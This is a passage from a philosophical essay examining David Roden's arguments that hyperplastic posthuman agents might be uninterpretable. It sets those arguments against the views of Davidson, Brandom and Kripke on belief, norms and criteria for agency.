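Wennemann, for example, requires agents to answer to reasons. He takes this requirement from Kant and adds that an agent must be able to reflect on itself as a member of a community.

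The second premise is the most doubtful. A fish that knew it could swim would be wrong to infer that all swimmers have fins, because jellyfish swim without them. A Kantian would reply that we work out what acting for a reason involves, rather than generalising from one case. Roden doubts that reflection can tell us this. He calls a feature of experience "dark" if having it gives us little understanding of it. For example, time seems to flow continuously, but we can't attend to it finely enough to check that it does. Being an agent may likewise tell us little about what agency requires.

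On an **unbounded** view, we have to learn from experience what posthuman agents are like. Under Roden's first version, the silent robot in the desert could count as an agent, but agents still had to maintain themselves. He later decided that even this requirement might exclude some agents.

### The hyperplastic agent

A **hyperplastic** agent can alter every part of itself, as finely as it likes, and remain an agent that can keep doing so. ("Plastic" here means able to alter itself, not able to reach the same end by different routes.) In *Reduction, Elimination and Radical Uninterpretability*, Roden imagines one with unpleasant memories connected with the taste of milk. A person might need hours of therapy to get rid of them, but the hyperplastic agent finds the relevant connections in its brain, or its equivalent, and changes them.

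His argument that we could not interpret such an agent relies on Donald Davidson's view of the mind. Davidson held that every mental event is also a physical event, but that no strict laws connect mental descriptions to physical ones. Suppose Helen sees blood in the kitchen and comes to believe that Justin has been murdered. Seeing the blood causes the belief, but any strict law covering the two events would describe the physical state of Helen and her surroundings, without mentioning murder or belief. Davidson's reason is that we ascribe beliefs by trying to make sense of everything a person says and does, and may have to revise any one ascription to fit the rest, whereas physical descriptions don't have to make sense of a person in this way.

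The argument then goes as follows:

1. A hyperplastic agent can alter any of the physical states on which its beliefs and desires depend.
2. Because no laws connect the physical with the mental, it can't infer from a planned physical change what it will believe or want afterwards.
3. Its past experience won't help much, because correlations that held for one design may fail for the next.
4. It can't rely on ordinary psychology either. A person can usually assume that she will keep a belief until she meets evidence against it, but a hyperplastic agent might delete the belief by accident while altering something else.
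5. So it has no use for the ideas of belief and desire in planning changes to itself or predicting what it will do.
6. Other hyperplastic agents, and people, would have no more success in using those ideas to predict it.

Roden concludes that talk of beliefs and desires would be useless for these agents, much as a street map would be useless in a city rebuilt every night. He does not conclude that beliefs and desires are unreal.

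### Could it learn what its changes do?

Useful predictions don't need the strict laws that Davidson rules out. An anaesthetist can predict that a patient will lose consciousness without knowing any law that connects chemistry with consciousness, because the drug has worked on many other patients. Roden anticipates this objection and replies that such correlations are reliable only for creatures whose basic design stays fairly constant.

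That is a good reply for an agent that is always redesigning itself. But an agent that *can* change any part of itself need not change every part, or any part at a given time. It could first alter a copy and see how it behaved, or keep most of its structure fixed so that what it had learned still applied. Even small changes are not always safe. One wrong digit in Ray's ancestor program could leave its offspring with no copying routine. That is a reason to test a change before adopting it, which a hyperplastic agent seems well equipped to do.

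The milk example also fits badly with the argument. In it, the agent knows which physical connections to change to stop an unpleasant memory, so it must already have learned a correlation between the physical and the mental. Roden could say that the correlation holds only until the next major alteration, but until then the agent can apparently make good use of psychology.

The sixth step faces a further difficulty, because we work out what other people believe without examining their brains. Davidson's "radical interpreter", who has to make sense of a stranger's language from scratch, starts from what the stranger says in various circumstances and assumes that the stranger is mostly rational and mostly right. If a hyperplastic agent went a year without modifying itself, we could try to interpret it in the same way. Engineers do something similar with trained networks. They can rarely tell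 from the weights what a network will do, but they could see from the CoinRun agent's behaviour that it was heading for the end of the level. So the gap between physics and psychology does not by itself prevent interpretation, and the argument depends mainly on how fast and how thoroughly the agent changes.

Whether an agent would change that much depends on what it wants. Roden took the idea of hyperplasticity from Omohundro's (2008) speculations about self-improving machines in *The Basic AI Drives*, but Omohundro expected such machines to become clearer about their goals and to represent them as utility functions. A machine that did this might keep the same goal while redesigning everything else about itself.

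Roden himself supposes a hyperplastic agent would have an "Agenda", a list of what it wants its alterations to achieve. He argues only that the list could not mention beliefs, desires or values. It would have to describe states the agent could reliably infer from its physical make-up, such as a certain charge in its batteries. But keeping the batteries charged is a goal in the sense used here. Without knowing what the agent believed, an experimenter could drain them and see whether it found another way to recharge.

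The test would fail if the Agenda changed too often, since the experimenter couldn't tell a blocked goal from an abandoned one, as happened with the dog that stopped wanting to leave the cave when it felt the frost. But an agent with a lasting Agenda might be recognisable as goal-directed even if we could never interpret it as believing anything. If Roden's argument works, it shows that one familiar way of understanding agents would fail, but he needs more to show that we couldn't recognise a hyperplastic agent as an agent at all.

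### Did Roden contradict himself?

Roden has taken different positions on whether we could understand posthumans. In the abstract of *Deconstruction and Excision in Philosophical Posthumanism* (Roden 2010), he allowed that they might be "unintelligible in human terms". In the chapter that introduced the disconnection thesis, he denied that there were any grounds for thinking them uninterpretable in principle. By 2016 he again thought there might be "radical aliens" (quoted in *dark posthumanism the weird template*, 2016).

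In the chapter, Roden based this denial on his view that humans have no essential features. If humans could *never* understand some being, he reasoned, that inability would be an essential feature of human thought. In better conditions, we might understand many things that we don't understand now. The technology that produced posthumans might also produce go-betweens, such as people who could think both in sentences and in whatever posthumans used instead.

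This fits the later argument if "uninterpretable" means uninterpretable in terms of belief and desire. Roden says that we could not understand hyperplastic agents without abandoning the framework we use to understand ourselves, which leaves open that we might abandon it. In *On Reason and Spectral Machines* he says that they need not be uninterpretable to everyone, only to creatures who interpret one another as we do. A go-between with a new vocabulary might therefore be able to interpret them even if we could not.

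But reconciling the two positions this way weakens the case against criteria. If somebody could learn to interpret a hyperplastic agent in other terms, they could presumably also learn to recognise it as an agent in those terms. Roden would be right that we have no suitable criterion now, but not that there couldn't be one. The stronger 2018 claim, that we are considering agents we could not recognise as agents, is hard to reconcile with the chapter unless "could not" means "could not as we are".

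### Does every agent maintain itself?

A bacterium maintains its membrane and a mammal keeps its blood warm, but Roden sees no reason to assume that posthumans would keep any comparable feature of themselves within fixed limits. A hyperplastic agent might change its boundary, materials and way of getting energy, and only its ability to change would have to stay the same. Roden therefore drops self-maintenance as a feature shared by all agents.

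One could object that a hyperplastic agent does maintain something, because it has to avoid any alteration that would end its hyperplasticity. It is like a club that can change its name, its members, its premises and every rule except the one that lets it make changes. Roden would answer that this has almost nothing in common with what living things do, so calling it self-maintenance leaves out most of the theory behind the term. He is probably right, though never disabling its own power to change could still be a useful trait to look for.

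If we take away reasons, language, beliefs and self-maintenance, it is no longer obvious what makes something an agent. Roden presents the problem as an argument between Scylla and Charybdis, the two sea monsters of Greek myth. Scylla says that hyperplastic agents are agents and we can't recognise them, so agency extends beyond what we can recognise. Charybdis finds this absurd. She says that a concept can't apply to something nobody could apply it to, so hyperplastic "agents" are not agents.

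Scylla's position is less strange than it sounds, since a meteorite at the bottom of the sea is still a meteorite even if nobody could ever find it. But we know that what makes the rock a meteorite is that it fell from space, and Scylla's position doesn't explain what makes an unrecognisable thing an agent. This is awkward because a hyperplastic thing must, by definition, keep its agency through every change, and we can't tell what that requires without some idea of what agency is.

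Roden also objects to defining agents as whatever we call agents under our present practices. This definition depends on us, so he thinks it is no help when the question is what might exist after people have changed beyond recognition or disappeared.

### Davidson, Brandom and the missing interpreter

Davidson's argument about belief supports Charybdis better than our habits of speech do. He argued that believing something involves understanding that one might be wrong, which requires a concept of belief. In his view, only a creature that can attribute true and false beliefs to others has that concept, and this takes a shared language. We may say a dog knows that its master is home. Davidson thought that if the master is also the president of the bank, we have no real idea how to say whether the dog knows that the president of the bank is home.

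We explain a frog's fly-catching by saying that it wants flies, but Robert Brandom thinks the content of that "want" comes from us. He argues that interpreters cannot all get their meaning from other interpreters in this way, because the chain would never end, so some creatures must have thoughts of their own. Brandom thinks they have them because they belong to a community whose members hold one another to what they say and keep track of what each is committed and entitled to.

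On this kind of view, an agent must be able to get things right or wrong by a standard it can recognise. If nothing a hyperplastic agent did could count as a mistake, its changes would be mere events, like changes in the weather, and calling it an agent would add nothing. This is the strongest reply to Roden because it explains why something outside all interpretation and all norms would not be an agent, however powerful it was.

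Roden answers by asking how a community gets its norms in the first place. Brandom cannot say that a norm is just a regularity in what people do, because any finite stretch of behaviour fits many regularities. Saul Kripke's example is a person who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. All her answers fit ordinary addition, but they also fit an invented operation that Kripke called "quus":

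**x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise**

Someone asked to combine 60 and 10 should say 70 if she is following the first rule and 5 if she is following the second. Nothing in her past answers shows which rule she was following.

Brandom's solution is that norms exist because people treat some actions as correct and others as incorrect. But he also accepts that creatures without language came first, so this treatment must have begun as simple behaviour, such as letting someone through a door or punishing them. Roden, following Anandi Hattiangadi, objects that the original problem then returns. If a doorkeeper lets in people with tickets, and everyone he has admitted so far was born within five miles, his behaviour fits both the rule that ticket-holders may enter and a rule that admits only ticket-holders born within five miles.

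We could say that he thinks of the rule in one way and not the other, but that assumes he already has thoughts, which the account was supposed to explain. Or we could say that he follows the rule that a competent interpreter would attribute to him, but then we need to know what makes an interpreter competent, and the theory doesn't explain that. In *Promethean and Posthuman Freedom*, Roden makes much the same complaint about the philosopher Ray Brassier, who also explains the thinking subject through rules.

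Brandom's defenders have some replies. *On Reason and Spectral Machines* mentions one from John Heil and C. B. Martin, who treat a disposition as a real feature of a person that something can block. Someone disposed to add may still give a wrong answer because she is tired, just as a fragile glass may not break because it is packed. If so, there may be a fact about which rule she follows that doesn't depend on an interpreter, but Brandom rejects explanations of this kind. *Indeterminacy and Norm-Grounding in Brandom* (2020) suggests that parts of his later work on Hegel can be read as an attempt to meet the difficulty.

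Even without these replies, Roden's answer only weakens an argument that no agent could be as strange as he imagines. It gives us no reason to think that there could be one. By his own account, his objection to explaining thought by interpretation is that it is unilluminating, not that it is false. Brandom could be right that agents need shared norms even if he cannot explain how norms began, just as people knew that plants needed light long before they could explain why.

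### No criterion, or no complete one?

Suppose hyperplastic agents are possible and fail every test we have. Then passing those tests is not necessary for being an agent, but passing one might still be sufficient. Similarly, a temperature of 40 degrees is a sign of illness even though many ill people have normal temperatures.

Some imagined cases would satisfy nearly everyone. The table compares three of them under the accounts discussed here, assuming that the first robot and its visitors can hold each other to what they say.

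| What an agent must do | Desert robot that repairs itself and explains its reasons to visitors | Desert robot that repairs itself in silence | Agent that redesigns itself and its Agenda every minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to reasons and shared norms (Wennemann, Brandom) | Yes | No | No |
| Maintain itself (Roden's first unbounded view) | Yes | Yes | Not in any familiar sense |
| Persist towards an end when something blocks it | Yes | Yes | Not detectably |

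If the talking robot had once depended on people, and a technical change had let it live without them and pursue purposes of its own, we could call this a disconnection without waiting for a complete theory of agency. We would need records to show where its purposes came from and a long enough trial to show that it no longer needed people, but these are ordinary practical difficulties. But we could not conclude that something was not an agent just because it showed none of the signs.

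The argument counts against a complete criterion, one that would identify every disconnection and nothing else, but not against partial criteria, which people could add to as they came across new cases. Roden once expected something like this. He argued in the earlier chapter that nobody could predict a disconnection from its starting conditions, but that after observing one, people might predict others of the same type from similar causes. They could notice the first one, though, only if it showed some sign they already understood.

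It is also unclear how much we can learn about systems we could build from an imagined agent that can alter itself without limit. Roden concedes that significant hyperplasticity may be impossible in a world like ours, and calls the example "salutary not demonstrative". Physicists can learn about real slopes by imagining frictionless ones because they know how the behaviour changes as friction decreases. Nobody has shown that agents become steadily harder to interpret as they become better able to alter themselves. An agent that could alter itself very finely, but valued being predictable to its partners, might be easier to interpret than a moody person. The example is a fair warning against assuming that every agent must think as we do, but it is not evidence that an unrecognisable agent is likely.

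Roden concludes from the lack of criteria that we can identify and evaluate posthumans only by making or becoming them, and that people therefore can't properly decide in advance whether to do so. *Non-Philosophy and Speculative Posthumanism* (Konior and Roden, 2020) returns to the idea that we have no access to such possibilities before we produce them. This is plausible for beings that are merely new, since people often learn from a working prototype what no theory predicted. It is less plausible for agents that nobody could recognise, because the people who made one would not know that they had succeeded. They would have to change themselves first, without knowing which changes would help.
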